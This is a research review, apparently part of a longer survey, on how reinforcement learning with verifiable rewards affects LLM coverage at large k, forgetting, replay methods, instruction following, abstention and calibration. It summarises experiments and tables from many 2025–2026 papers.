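Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, compared models trained by RLVR with their starting models at large values of k. For maths, they started from Qwen2.5 base models with 7 to 32 billion parameters and an 8-billion-parameter Llama base model, and drew 128 or 1,024 responses per problem. For code and visual reasoning, they started from models that could already follow instructions.

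The trained models scored higher than the base models at pass@1 in all three areas. The base models overtook them as k, the number of attempts allowed per problem, grew into the tens or hundreds. On Minerva, a set of maths and science questions, the 32-billion-parameter base model scored about 9 points higher than its trained version at k = 128.

The team also ran GRPO on a 7-billion-parameter Qwen base model and tested it along the way. Each cell gives pass@1, then pass@256:

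| Training steps | Training problems | Held-out problems | MATH500 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 9.9 / 67.2 | 10.2 / 69.1 | 34.5 / 96.2 |
| 150 | 26.1 / 66.3 | 25.1 / 68.3 | 74.4 / 97.2 |
| 300 | 33.6 / 65.3 | 27.1 / 66.6 | 75.4 / 96.0 |
| 450 | 42.5 / 64.3 | 28.3 / 63.9 | 76.3 / 95.4 |

On held-out problems, most of the gain in pass@1 came early in training, while most of the loss in pass@256 came late. Between steps 150 and 450, pass@1 rose by 3.2 points and pass@256 fell by 4.4, so a team that cared about coverage might have stopped at step 150.

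Part of the gap comes from the trained model's outputs being less varied. When the researchers raised its temperature until its outputs were as varied as the base model's, its pass@k improved slightly but stayed below the base model's. Adding a KL penalty with a beta of 0.001 barely changed pass@1 but made pass@128 much lower. They concluded that current RLVR makes a model better at finding solutions it could already produce, and that the starting model's coverage limits what training can achieve.

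### Lucky guesses and longer training

One objection to pass@k is that it rewards guessing. Every AIME answer is a whole number from 0 to 999, so a program that guessed at random would have a 64% chance of solving a given problem at least once in 1,024 attempts.

In *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs*, Wen, Liu and colleagues (2025) counted a response as correct only if both its answer and its reasoning were right. They compared a 32-billion-parameter Qwen base model with a version trained using DAPO, and had an 8-billion-parameter model judge the reasoning in each response several times. Under ordinary pass@k, the base model caught up with the trained one as k increased, which Yue and colleagues had also found. When the reasoning also had to be right, the trained model stayed ahead on the 2024 and 2025 AIME up to k = 1,024.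 The two models differed little on two easier tests, and the trained model showed no improvement on Minerva.

Guessing can't explain all of the lost coverage, though. Yue and colleagues saw the same crossover in code, where a lucky guess almost never passes every unit test. They also read the successful responses to the hardest problems in GSM8K, a set of school-level word problems. The base model had at least one sound solution for 24 of the 25 problems it had answered correctly, and the trained model had one for 23 of 25. Wen and colleagues' judge required reasoning to be complete as well as accurate, so a base model that skips steps may have lost credit for problems it could solve.

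Wen's team also explains why rewarding only the answer can improve reasoning. Suppose 30% of responses reason correctly and reach the right answer 90% of the time, while the rest reason badly and reach it 20% of the time. The average reward is 0.41. On average, sound responses score 0.49 above that and flawed ones 0.21 below, so training favours sound reasoning. But it still reinforces a flawed response that happens to reach the right answer. After 180 steps of the team's own training run, the model answered most of the easier training questions correctly, but a substantial share of those correct answers still had faulty reasoning.

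The other main objection is that earlier runs were too short and too narrow. ProRL trained for much longer on a wider mix of tasks and argues that this expands what a model can solve, though Wen and colleagues note that it also acknowledges some loss in pass@k. NVIDIA's *Scaling Up RL* used about 136,000 problems from five areas and reports pass@1 gains of 14.7% in maths and 54.8% on logic puzzles, but pass@1 gains don't establish whether coverage grew.

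*The Invisible Leash* (Wu, Xuan and colleagues, 2025) later reached a more pessimistic conclusion than ProRL, with which it shares four authors. It counted the questions on which RLVR models gained or lost access to a verified solution, and found more losses than gains overall. In some models, individual token choices became more varied even as the final answers became more alike, so high token entropy alone doesn't guarantee varied answers.

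### Agent tasks reopen the question

Until 2026, nearly all the evidence came from maths and code. *Sharpening Tax in Post-Training* (Oh, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) studied agent tasks, in which a model calls tools over many turns. It compared 14 base models, with 3 to 35 billion parameters, with their released post-trained versions on three benchmarks. The base models got a simple prompt and a lenient parser to help them call tools. The post-trained models used each benchmark's standard set-up because they performed worse with the extra help.

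The biggest shift they describe was on WebShop, a simulated shopping site, with the 31-billion-parameter Gemma 4 model:

| Result over 128 attempts | Base model | Post-trained model |
|---|---|---|
| Always solved | 0.0% | 26.0% |
| Sometimes solved | 87.6% | 30.0% |
| Never solved | 12.4% | 44.0% |

The base model overtook the post-trained one after about three attempts. With the 4-billion-parameter Gemma, the post-trained version still led after 128.

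In 36 of 42 pairings of model and benchmark, extra attempts helped the base model more than the released model, as measured by the "sharpening tax". A positive tax doesn't always mean lost coverage, because a model that reaches its ceiling in fewer attempts also gains less from retries. The released models had also been through SFT and other training that their developers have not fully disclosed, so these results can't isolate the effect of reinforcement learning.

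Oh and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model with PPO on Sokoban, a box-pushing puzzle. Pass@1 rose from 20.7% to 46.5%, while pass@128 fell from 76.6% to 55.0%. They then repeated the training with a higher sampling temperature for prompts the model usually failed and a lower one for those it usually solved. That run reached 61.1% at pass@1 and 69.7% at pass@128. Both scores were higher than in the first run, but pass@128 was still below the original model's.

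As of late 2026, there is strong evidence that reinforcement learning often reduces coverage. The evidence is weaker for the stronger claim that it can't take a model beyond what it could already solve.

### Telling sharpening from new problem-solving

A single fine-tuning run can both sharpen a model and produce new problem-solving. Sharpening makes solutions the model already had more likely. It raises pass@1 but does not raise coverage, and it lowers coverage when the favoured solutions displace those that other problems need. New problem-solving means succeeding on problems that the starting model could not solve in any realistic number of attempts, which raises coverage.

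To tell them apart, a team can draw the same large number of responses from both models and sort the problems by which model ever solved them. For the 7-billion-parameter Qwen model on the 2024 AIME, the lists published by Yue and colleagues give:

| | Trained model solved it | Trained model never did |
|---|---|---|
| Starting model solved it | 19 | 4 |
| Starting model never did | 0 | 7 |

This looks like pure sharpening with some loss. In a sample of their coding problems, the same count shows four lost and one gained.

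Problems in the bottom-left cell may not show a new ability, because a model that fails 128 times in a row could still have a success rate of up to about 2%. Drawing many more responses from the starting model on those problems, and reading any that succeed, is a useful check. The four apparent losses need the same check with the trained model.

Logic puzzles provide a more convincing example of new problem-solving. Shen and colleagues trained a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model on puzzles about knights, who always tell the truth, and knaves, who always lie. Pass@1 rose from 6.5% to 93.4%, and pass@64 from 76.4% to 98.0%.

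A puzzle with three to seven inhabitants has only 8 to 128 possible answers, so random guessing would score about 5% on the test set with one attempt and 78% with 64. The starting model did about as well, which makes its high pass@64 poor evidence that it could solve the puzzles at all. The guessing objection is strong here, and comparing the starting and trained models at large k badly understates what training added.

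### Solved problems that slip away

Comparing the first and last checkpoints misses problems that the model learned to solve during the run but could no longer solve by the end. Qin, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Solve, Forgetting to Retain*, looked for such problems while training an 8-billion-parameter Qwen vision-language model with GRPO on about 123,000 problems. They call the continual gain and loss of solved problems "correct-set turnover".

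Accuracy on the validation problems levelled off after about 100 steps, but the number of problems the model had once solved and now got wrong kept growing. By step 450, the last one plotted, the model had solved about 500 validation problems at some point and was getting roughly 190 of those wrong.

Chance probably accounts for some of the 190. The team also drew 64 responses to each of 700 validation problems. The starting model had solved 292 of these at least once but in no more than half of its attempts. After GRPO, the model never solved 32 of the 292. Chance affects even this count, because a model with a 1 in 64 success rate on a problem has more than a one-in-three chance of failing all 64 attempts.

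Qin and colleagues attribute the losses to updates for other problems, which can make the model worse at a problem it has mastered. GRPO gets no signal from a problem while the model has it mastered. Once the model starts to get it wrong sometimes, the problem could provide a useful signal again, but only if training returns to it. With 256 problems per batch, one pass through this dataset takes about 480 steps, and no problem repeats during that pass.

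ReMind corrects for forgetting by keeping a queue of problems the model has mastered. Every fifth step, problems from the queue replace 10% of the batch, so they make up about 2% of training overall. The current model generates new answers to them. If all its answers to a problem are correct, the problem leaves the queue. Otherwise, the model learns from the mixed results and the problem goes to the back of the queue.

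Of 1,275 such reviews, 269 (21%) had at least one wrong response. The 21% is not a forgetting rate, because the reviews include repeats of the same problem, and a model with a steady 95% success rate would make at least one mistake in a third of reviews with eight responses.

Comparisons with ordinary GRPO are more informative:

| Measure | GRPO | GRPO with ReMind |
|---|---|---|
| Average of eight image-and-text benchmarks | 60.25 | 64.06 |
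| Once-solved validation problems now wrong | about 190 | about 155 |
| Of the 292 harder problems, never solved after training | 32 | 20 |
| Problems that passed review by step 200 and later failed at least one of 16 attempts | 15.3% | 11.5% |

Three further ReMind runs averaged 64.18 on the benchmarks, so the original score was not due to a lucky random seed. Reviewing randomly chosen earlier problems, whether or not the model had mastered them, scored 62.92 and achieved about 70% of ReMind's improvement over GRPO. Much of the benefit therefore seems to come from seeing old problems again, and less from how ReMind chooses them.

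When the researchers delayed the review of mastered problems by 5 to 40 steps, the model retained fewer of them than with immediate review, and the gap grew with the delay. Raising review's share of training from 2% to 10% lowered the benchmark average to 62.83, perhaps because it displaced new problems.

### Why a fixed dataset gives a shifting signal

Shen and colleagues show that a model can forget while training on randomly drawn prompts from a single fixed dataset, not only when it moves from one dataset to another. This happens because the model itself determines which prompts it learns from. They call this endogenous forgetting.

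Suppose GRPO draws a group of eight responses per problem. If the model solves a problem 1% of the time, only 7.7% of groups contain both right and wrong answers. At a success rate of 50%, 99% of groups are mixed, and at 99%, only 7.7% are. Because the training signal comes from mixed groups, a problem contributes mostly while the model is halfway through learning it. As the model improves, its responses to any given problem change and the signal moves to harder problems, creating an unplanned curriculum.

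To test whether the order of this curriculum causes forgetting, the team saved the responses with positive advantages from GRPO runs. They then used SFT to train fresh copies of the starting model on those responses, either in their original order or shuffled. Both versions saw exactly the same data for one epoch. Each cell gives the result for the original order, then for the shuffled one:

| Task and model | Pass@1 | Pass@64 | Unrecovered loss |
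|---|---|---|---|
| Logic puzzles, Qwen2.5 3B | 51.0 / 47.9 | 79.6 / 79.2 | 9.5 / 7.2 |
| Maths, Qwen2.5 3B | 23.2 / 26.0 | 51.9 / 59.4 | 7.9 / 3.6 |
| Maths, Llama 3.2 3B | 21.5 / 22.2 | 46.8 / 52.1 | 7.3 / 4.4 |
| Coding, Qwen2.5 3B | 66.1 / 64.8 | 84.7 / 85.1 | 4.7 / 2.9 |
| Coding, Llama 3.2 3B | 53.2 / 57.0 | 71.2 / 77.6 | 12.4 / 4.3 |
| Coding, Qwen3 1.7B | 61.7 / 62.8 | 77.6 / 79.3 | 7.3 / 2.8 |

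Shuffling the data reduced unrecovered loss, the fall from each problem's best success rate so far, in all six cases and improved coverage in five. The original order produced larger gains at each problem's best point, which were enough to give it a higher final pass@1 in two cases. Since the data were identical, the order must account for the differences.

The saved responses left out problems that the model had answered correctly every time. When the team put those problems back and repeated the experiment, the original order still caused more forgetting. So Qin and colleagues' explanation, that mastered problems stop providing a signal, can't fully account for the forgetting.

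### Replaying past successes

A real run can't shuffle responses that the model has yet to write, but it can go back to old ones. Shen and colleagues stored correct responses during GRPO and added an SFT term that keeps them likely:

$$\mathcal{J}_{\text{GRPO}}(\theta)+\lambda\,\mathbb{E}_{(x,y^+)\sim\text{store}}\left[\frac{1}{|y^+|}\ln\pi_\theta(y^+\mid x)\right]$$

Here $y^+$ is a stored correct response to prompt $x$, and $\lambda$, set to 0.1, controls the strength of replay. The method favours problems that the model now often fails to solve. A problem solved in 2 of its latest 8 attempts starts with a weight of 0.75, while one solved in 7 of 8 starts with 0.125. After each replay, the problem's weight drops to zero and recovers over one epoch, so a few hard problems don't dominate.

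The first three columns of results give pass@1, then pass@64:

| Task and model | Starting model | GRPO | GRPO with replay | Unrecovered loss without / with replay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Knights and knaves, Qwen2.5 3B | 6.5 / 76.4 | 93.4 / 98.0 | 96.6 / 100.0 | 5.7 / 2.4 |
| Letter arithmetic, Qwen2.5 3B | 0.4 / 22.4 | 31.8 / 31.8 | 58.6 / 59.4 | 0.2 / 1.7 |
| Maths, Qwen2.5 3B | 15.5 / 63.6 | 23.1 / 54.0 | 25.5 / 62.7 | 9.6 / 3.4 |
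| Maths, Llama 3.2 3B | 12.3 / 60.2 | 19.7 / 42.7 | 19.9 / 57.8 | 7.7 / 1.7 |
| Maths, Qwen3 8B | 23.7 / 77.3 | 34.4 / 68.8 | 41.3 / 75.5 | 17.5 / 4.5 |
| Coding, Qwen3 1.7B | 32.2 / 84.8 | 63.0 / 70.3 | 65.2 / 83.7 | 7.9 / 4.1 |
| Coding, Qwen2.5 3B | 42.4 / 85.8 | 66.7 / 80.0 | 67.0 / 83.5 | 6.3 / 3.2 |
| Coding, Llama 3.2 3B | 23.8 / 80.8 | 60.5 / 69.8 | 59.6 / 77.9 | 9.1 / 6.6 |

Replay raised scores most on letter arithmetic, where each letter in an addition stands for a digit. Pass@1 ended 27 points higher than with ordinary GRPO, and pass@64 ended 28 points higher. Replay reduced unrecovered loss most with Qwen3 8B on maths, by 13 points, and raised pass@1 there by almost 7. With Llama on maths, it made almost no difference to pass@1 but left coverage 15 points higher. In all six maths and coding runs, replay preserved most of the old coverage but didn't add to it, and pass@64 ended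 slightly below its starting value.

Replay did worse in two cases. It lowered pass@1 by 0.9 points on coding with Llama, and it raised unrecovered loss from 0.2 to 1.7 points on letter arithmetic. The second result is less worrying than it looks, because ordinary GRPO stopped improving within about 150 steps, which left the model with little to lose. Its pass@1 and pass@64 were both 31.8%, so it solved each problem either every time or never. Training had no signal without problems that the model solved only some of the time. Replay kept some of these problems and nearly doubled the final accuracy.

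Replay can also limit learning. It reduced the attained gain in every maths and coding run (from 15.1 to 9.3 points for Llama on maths), so it improves final accuracy only when it reduces losses by more than it reduces gains. When the team added replay to the SFT experiment with responses in their original order, pass@1 fell in three of the six cases.

The runs with and without replay used the same number of gradient steps, but each replay step also processed stored responses, so the replay runs used more compute. The largest model had 8 billion parameters. All the stored responses came from the training task, so these experiments give no reason to expect that replaying maths solutions would protect a model's French or its refusals.

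### Why a reference penalty protected less

Shen and colleagues also tried a KL penalty towards the starting model, with beta set to 0.001 and 0.01. On maths, both values reduced what the model learned, left more unrecovered loss than replay, and gave lower pass@1 and pass@64 than replay. On coding, where the starting models already solved more than 80% of problems within 64 attempts, the stronger penalty kept most of that coverage but sharply limited the gains.

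A fixed reference model captures only what the model could do at the start, so it can't protect a solution learned at step 200 and lost at step 400. It also discourages every departure from the starting model, even where that model was wrong. Replay uses only responses that a checker has marked correct, including those learned during training.

The penalty was also less reliable than replay at high learning rates. On maths, ordinary GRPO collapsed at learning rates of 3 × 10⁻⁶ and 6 × 10⁻⁶. The penalty didn't consistently prevent the collapse, while the runs with replay stayed stable and kept improving.

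### Choosing between review and replay

ReMind stores only the problems and samples new responses from the current model. If all the new responses to a problem fail, reviewing it provides no training signal. Replay can still train the model on the old solution, although that solution may become less like what the current model would write. Qin and colleagues found that ReMind beat three methods that reuse old responses, the best of which averaged 62.02 on their benchmarks. They did not test it against the replay method of Shen and colleagues, so it is unclear which of the two preserves more of the model's capabilities.

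For a run on a narrow task with a reliable checker, the evidence on coverage is better for replay than for review, because the ReMind results include accuracy and retention but not pass@k. Review is easier to add to a large run that passes through its data only once, and it took 3% of the total time in the ReMind experiment.

The validation set should include many problems that the starting model solves only occasionally. In maths and coding, Shen and colleagues found the largest losses on problems that the starting model solved in 10% to 25% of attempts. In the vision-language model, declines were most common on problems that the starting model solved in at most 10% of attempts. A validation set of problems the model nearly always solves would miss most of this damage.

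## Checking general knowledge, instruction following and admission of ignorance

After reinforcement learning on maths, a model usually does about as well as before on tests of science, coding and common sense, and often better. Its behaviour gets worse more clearly. It may ignore a request about format, invent a tool it doesn't have, or answer a question that has no answer. SFT on long chains of reasoning can cause some of the same problems. Many published reasoning models have had both kinds of training, so you can't tell from their scores alone which one caused the problems.

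### From maths to other tasks

Huan, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Does Math Reasoning Improve General LLM Capabilities?*, tested more than 20 published reasoning models. They used four maths tests, four tests of other reasoning (science, coding, planning and medicine) and four that need little reasoning. For each group $g$ of tests, they averaged the relative gains over the starting model and divided by the same average for maths:

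$$\mathrm{TI}_g=100\times\frac{\Delta R_g}{\Delta R_{\text{maths}}},\qquad \Delta R_g=\frac{1}{|g|}\sum_{b\in g}\frac{R_b^{\text{after}}-R_b^{\text{before}}}{R_b^{\text{before}}}$$

If maths scores improved, a transferability index of 30 means the other group's relative gain was 30% as large as the gain in maths, and a negative index means the other group's scores fell on average.

On the tests that need little reasoning, all nine SFT models in their comparison had a negative index, from −3 to −166. Five of the six models trained by reinforcement learning had a positive index, and the exception, DAPO-Qwen-32B, scored −6.8. However, seven of the nine SFT models began as instruction-tuned models, while all six reinforcement-learning models began as base models, which had fewer trained behaviors to lose.

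A controlled experiment removed that difference. The team trained Qwen3-14B-Base on 47,000 maths problems, once by SFT on correct solutions from a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model in its thinking mode, and once by GRPO with a reward for correct answers and no reference penalty:

| Test | Base model | SFT | GRPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maths, average of four | 27.7 | 49.8 | 53.8 |
| GPQA, graduate science | 42.6 | 55.9 | 57.7 |
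| LiveCodeBench, coding | 29.7 | 21.9 | 40.6 |
| ACPBench, planning | 10.7 | 68.6 | 65.4 |
| HeadQA, medicine | 37.6 | 34.8 | 40.2 |
| CoQA, questions about a passage | 10.0 | 1.7 | 28.2 |
| MC-TACO, common sense about time | 67.7 | 38.2 | 74.0 |
| IFEval, instruction following | 69.2 | 42.3 | 70.0 |
| HaluEval, spotting invented content | 35.7 | 2.3 | 40.7 |

The GRPO model beat the base model on every test, which is good evidence that maths training need not damage other skills, but weaker evidence that it improves them. The model's index for the last four tests was +29.3, but about 88% of that came from CoQA, where the base model's score was so low that an 18-point gain counts as 182%. Without CoQA, the index would be about 5.

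The index can also rank models misleadingly, so the plain scores are a better guide to what a model lost. A second SFT model, trained on solutions written without the thinking mode, averaged 29.0 on the last four tests, compared with 21.1 for the SFT model in the table. Its index was still much worse, −250 against −41, because the formula divides by the gain in maths, and this model had gained little.

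Some of the SFT losses probably reflect unusable answers. HaluEval asks yes-or-no questions, so a model that guessed would score about 50%, and a score of 2.3% suggests that the scoring script could seldom find a yes or no in the output. The SFT learning rate, 5 × 10⁻⁵, was also 50 times the one used for GRPO. Joshi and colleagues saw a 33-point loss at that same rate, and gentler settings eliminated it. The experiment therefore shows that this SFT recipe did more damage than GRPO, but not that every SFT recipe would.

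Huan and colleagues also measured how much fine-tuning changed the models' outputs on prompts unrelated to maths. On IFEval, the divergence from the base model was 0.019 for the GRPO model and 0.283 for the SFT model trained without the thinking mode. When asked to write a resignation email, the GRPO model ranked only 14 tokens differently from the base model, and most of them suited the task. An SFT model ranked 158 differently, including many instances of "Wait" and "Alternatively", which belong in a long maths solution.

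### Perception and general knowledge

Phan, Yang and colleagues (2025) are more worried about forgetting in *Beyond Reasoning Gains*. They compared published vision-language reasoning models with the models they were trained from and found that most had become worse at perception and less robust to distorted images. Many of these models had been through several kinds of training, so the comparison can't isolate the effect of reinforcement learning. Answer formatting affects the scores here too. One model, Vision-R1-7B, scored exactly zero on a multiple-choice test about science diagrams, which is worse than guessing.

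In their own, more informative experiment, they trained Qwen2.5-VL-7B, an instruction-tuned model, only on visual reasoning problems and without a reference penalty. Its score for segmentation (marking out the part of an image that a question refers to) fell from 65.1 to 57.6, and its score for reading text in images fell from 39.5 to 38.6. Its scores on the other seven tests rose, including those for general visual questions (71.8 to 77.8) and questions from blind users about their own photos (50.8 to 62.5).

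Phan and colleagues explain the loss by saying that the reward and any KL penalty are both computed on the current task, so neither protects skills that the task doesn't use. Their experiments don't test this explanation directly, because the only run with a penalty also trained on general data. Adding general data kept the segmentation score at about 65 with or without the penalty.

The lower segmentation score may come from a habit of reasoning at length rather than from worse vision. When the team also rewarded the model on segmentation tasks, it quickly cut its reasoning from several hundred characters to a few dozen, so long reasoning evidently didn't help. A model trained only on reasoning problems can't learn this, and may keep reasoning at length on tasks where it hurts performance.

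*Reinforcement World Model Learning for LLM-based Agents* (2026) trained models to predict how a simulated household or a customer-service system would respond to their actions. On MMLU-Redux, a test of broad knowledge, one model fell from 77.3 to 74.9 with reinforcement learning and to 67.2 with supervised fine-tuning. A stronger model started at 87.8 and lost less than a point with either method. The small losses from reinforcement learning fit the results of Shenfeld's and Chen's teams on general benchmarks.

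### Following instructions while reasoning

A user may ask for a solution in under 500 words, or one without commas. A checker that looks only at the final number gives no credit for complying. Fu, Gu and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Reasoning, Losing Control*, built a test of 420 maths problems with one to three such constraints attached, all of which a program can verify. They then trained four Qwen models on maths in three ways. The table gives the percentage of prompts on which each model met every constraint:

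| Starting model | Before training | GRPO only | SFT only | SFT, then GRPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 1.5B | 10.0 | 9.5 | 7.9 | 7.9 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 16.0 | 10.5 | 7.9 | 7.6 |
| Qwen2.5-Math 1.5B | 9.3 | 8.3 | 7.9 | 7.1 |
| Qwen2.5-Math 7B | 9.8 | 7.9 | 8.1 | 8.6 |

Every kind of training lowered the score, but only one of the GRPO losses is large enough to distinguish from chance. After GRPO, the 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model complied on 23 fewer prompts, and the other three models on 2 to 8 fewer. SFT on long solutions from a stronger reasoning model lowered the score more than GRPO did for three of the four models. All four models followed these constraints badly before training, so the experiment provides little evidence about a finished chat model that follows most instructions.

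Results from instruction-tuned models help fill that gap. In *The Reasoning Trap*, Yin, Sha and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct with GRPO to reason and then call tools. Its IFEval score fell from 62.4 to 59.8, and its score on a test with more complex instructions fell from 60.8 to 59.4. The two agents trained to predict their environments lost 2.0 and 1.1 points on IFEval. Any one of these drops could be chance, since IFEval has only about 500 prompts, but all the scores fell, so a small real loss is plausible.

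Reasoning before answering can make a model worse at following instructions, even without further training. *When Thinking Fails* (2025) asked 14 models to reason step by step before answering, and 13 of them did worse on IFEval than when they answered directly. Part of the harm that reasoning training seems to cause may therefore come from the model writing more before it answers, which puts the instruction further from the answer. Fu and colleagues tested this idea by repeating the constraint at the end of the reasoning. Qwen3-32B then complied on 59.3% of prompts instead of 43.8%, so it could follow many of the instructions it had previously failed to follow, though its maths accuracy fell from 70.0% to 63.8%.

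They also continued reinforcement learning on a 1.5-billion-parameter model already trained with SFT on DeepSeek-R1's solutions, varying its maximum response length. With a limit of 1,000 tokens, compliance rose from 17.1% to 19.1% while maths accuracy dropped from 36.1% to 28.7%. With 8,000 tokens, compliance fell to 14.3% and accuracy rose to 39.8%. The difference in compliance between the two limits is only 20 prompts, so the effect is uncertain, but a team that lengthens its model's reasoning should retest instruction following.

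Reinforcement learning doesn't inherently harm instruction following, because the abilities a model loses depend heavily on what the reward leaves out. *Instructions are all you need* (2025) rewarded the same distilled 1.5-billion-parameter model for following instructions and raised its IFEval score by 16.5 points. *VerIF* (2025) also rewarded instruction following and found no general decline in maths, reading or broad knowledge.

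### Answering questions that have no answer

Ordinary maths rewards don't account for whether a model admits what it doesn't know. A correct answer earns 1, while a wrong answer and "I don't know" both earn 0. Training therefore favours guessing over admitting ignorance, since even a wild guess that is right once in a hundred attempts earns 0.01 on average.

Shi, Zhao and Song (2025), in *The Hallucination Tax of Reinforcement Finetuning*, tested whether reinforcement learning makes models less likely to admit ignorance. They used PPO to train two base models and two instruction-tuned models, with 1.5 to 8 billion parameters, on about 40,000 competition problems. They then tested the models on questions with no answer, such as word problems with a key fact missing. Every prompt included an instruction to reply "I don't know" if the model didn't know the answer. On one set of word problems,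 Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct declined to answer 30% of the time before training and 8% afterwards. The other three models ended at 0% or 1%. None of the models had a new round of SFT, so the reinforcement learning caused the change.

When 10% of the training problems were replaced with unanswerable ones and the model was rewarded for declining them, the rate at which Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct declined such problems rose to 85%. It also declined 99% of unanswerable factual questions, which the training did not include. Accuracy fell moderately, from 90% to 85% on school-level word problems and from 57% to 50% on problems from a harder competition, and stayed at 72% on MATH-500.

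A rate of 99% may be too high, however. All the answerable test questions were maths problems, so the experiment doesn't show whether the model also began declining factual questions it could have answered. A fair test needs answerable and unanswerable questions from the same subject.

Yin and colleagues found a related problem in agents. They made requests that required a tool the model didn't have, such as asking for the current time in a particular village, and counted how often the model invented a tool or its output. After GRPO training on tool use, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct did this on 90.2% of requests, up from 34.8%. When the prompt offered an irrelevant tool, the rate rose from 54.7% to 100%. Over the same run, the model's score on a separate benchmark of real multi-turn tool use rose from 13.6% to 23.5%. A team that tracked only tool-use scores and IFEval would have missed the problem.

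GRPO on school-level maths problems also increased the rate of invented tools, so exposure to tools wasn't the only cause. Yin and colleagues blame the reasoning step. When they trained the model to call tools without reasoning first, the rate rose only to 41.4%. But that model also learned much less. Its reward on the training task rose from 0.22 to 0.28, while the model that reasoned reached 0.45. Comparing the two at equal reward would show how much of the difference in invented tools is due to reasoning and how much to the amount of learning.

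### Confidence in right and wrong answers

A model that always answers can still be useful if its stated confidence matches its accuracy, a property called calibration. Expected calibration error measures the average gap between confidence and accuracy across answers grouped by stated confidence. A model that claims 90% confidence in every answer but gets only half of them right has an error of 0.40.

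Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, trained Qwen2.5-7B, a base model, by GRPO on questions that require combining facts from several paragraphs. They used no SFT and no reference penalty. One run rewarded only correct answers. Another asked for a confidence $q$ between 0 and 1 and subtracted a Brier score, the squared gap between $q$ and the outcome:

$$R=c-(q-c)^2,\qquad c=1\text{ if correct, otherwise }0$$

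If an answer has a 10% chance of being right, claiming certainty earns −0.8 on average under this rule, and reporting 10% earns +0.01. Each cell gives accuracy, then calibration error:

| Model | Trained task | Average of six other tests |
|---|---|---|
| Base model | 39.7% / 0.53 | 53.3% / 0.40 |
| Reward for correctness only | 63.0% / 0.37 | 53.9% / 0.46 |
| Correctness and Brier score | 62.1% / 0.03 | 56.2% / 0.21 |

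The model trained with the ordinary reward probably reported near-100% confidence in almost every answer. A model that reported 100% confidence in every answer would have calibration errors of 0.37 and 0.46 at these accuracies, exactly the values in the table. Calibration probably seemed to improve on the trained task only because the model had become more accurate there, while it seemed to worsen elsewhere.

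The base model had little useful calibration to lose. On the six other tests, it gave a randomly chosen right answer higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one about 54% of the time. The trained model did so about 50% of the time, no better than chance, while the Brier version reached 68%. In a similar experiment on maths, a short SFT stage on 500 examples before the Brier training gave the best calibration but markedly lowered accuracy on other subjects. The researchers suspect that the SFT caused forgetting.

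Ma, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *Decoupling Reasoning and Confidence*, found that GRPO on maths made Qwen3-8B, a model that had already been through post-training, more overconfident. With thinking mode off, its average confidence rose from about 0.88 to above 0.98. Its overconfidence on the 2024 AIME, measured only over groups of answers where confidence exceeded accuracy, rose from 0.312 to 0.362.

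They argue that a right-or-wrong reward drives the model to put all its probability on one correct response. Their proof shows only that the reward allows this collapse.

It is unclear whether better calibration reduces accuracy. In the table above, the Brier term lowered accuracy on the trained task by less than a point, but Ma and colleagues found that it noticeably reduced maths accuracy in their model. They avoided this reduction by rewarding the answer and the stated confidence separately, and cut the average calibration error from 0.435 to 0.128.

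Calibration training can also work for agents. *Can an Agent Learn to Predict Its Own Failure?* (2026) used it on a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model that does household tasks in a text simulation. The model became better at predicting early in a task whether it would fail, and its success rate stayed at about 20%. Because the success rate didn't rise, the experiment doesn't show whether an agent can stay calibrated while it gets better at its task.

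### Telling a lost skill from a learned habit

A model that stops admitting ignorance may have lost the ability to recognise questions it cannot answer, or it may have learned to answer them anyway because answering was rewarded. Changing the reward may remove the habit, but a lost ability has to be taught again.

Zouak, Boukhalfa and colleagues (2026), in *Counterexample Generation via Per-Theorem Symbolic Verifiers*, provide the best test of this distinction. They trained Qwen3-4B to disprove false mathematical statements by giving a counterexample, which a program then checked. SFT on 1,000 examples came first, followed by GRPO with one of two rewards. Every statement in training was false. The team then showed the model 347 true theorems, where the right response to the usual prompt is to write NONE, meaning that no counterexample exists:

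| Model | Counterexamples found | True theorems recognised, usual prompt | True theorems recognised, asked "true or false" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 30% | 27% | 36% |
| After SFT | 35% | 0% | 21% |
| GRPO with partial credit | 50% | 34% | 73% |
| GRPO with outcome reward only | 50% | 65% | 84% |

SFT had taught the model that every statement has a counterexample. When asked directly, it labeled 70% of the true theorems false. The collapse to 0% occurred in all four training runs and in a second model, Gemma-3-4B.

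Training with either reward undid at least some of the damage, even though it included no true theorems. The knowledge needed to recognise a true theorem must therefore have survived SFT or come from a general improvement in maths. The result is more striking because the KL penalty used the SFT model as its reference, and so pulled the policy back towards the bad habit.

Over four runs, the outcome-only reward led by 33 points with the usual prompt, but by only 4 points, and not consistently, when the team asked directly. The two models seem to know about equally well which theorems are true, but they differ in whether they use that knowledge when the prompt asks for a counterexample. The outcome-only model wrote NONE for only 10% of the false statements, so it wasn't just giving up more often.

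Neither reward gave a positive score for abstaining. Under the outcome-only reward, answering NONE scored 0, the same as a wrong counterexample. The partial-credit reward gave up to 0.35 for a failed attempt and −0.20 for NONE, so any attempt the program could read scored higher than abstaining. Zouak and colleagues attribute the difference to partial credit, but only the partial-credit reward penalized NONE, and they did not test the effect of that penalty separately.

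Abstention recovered here but vanished in the experiments of Shi and colleagues, although in both cases a wrong answer earned the same as "I don't know". One likely reason for the difference is that the outcome-only reward here gave −1 for a counterexample that the program couldn't read. This happened in 18% of attempts after SFT, so when the model had no hope of finding a counterexample, an attempt earned less on average than answering NONE. With the ordinary maths reward, an attempt never earns less than admitting ignorance.

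Zouak and colleagues also argue that this can't be ordinary forgetting because the final model did better than the starting one. This argument is weaker. The starting model called only 2.6% of the theorems false and gave no verdict on 62%, usually because it ran out of tokens, so part of the gain may come from learning to finish an answer.

For other runs, a team can list the reward for a right answer, a wrong answer and an admission of ignorance. If the model's behaviour shifted towards what earns more reward, a learned habit is the more likely explanation. The reward doesn't explain the drop in segmentation or the small falls in broad knowledge in this way, so interference with existing skills is more plausible there.

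### The evidence by ability

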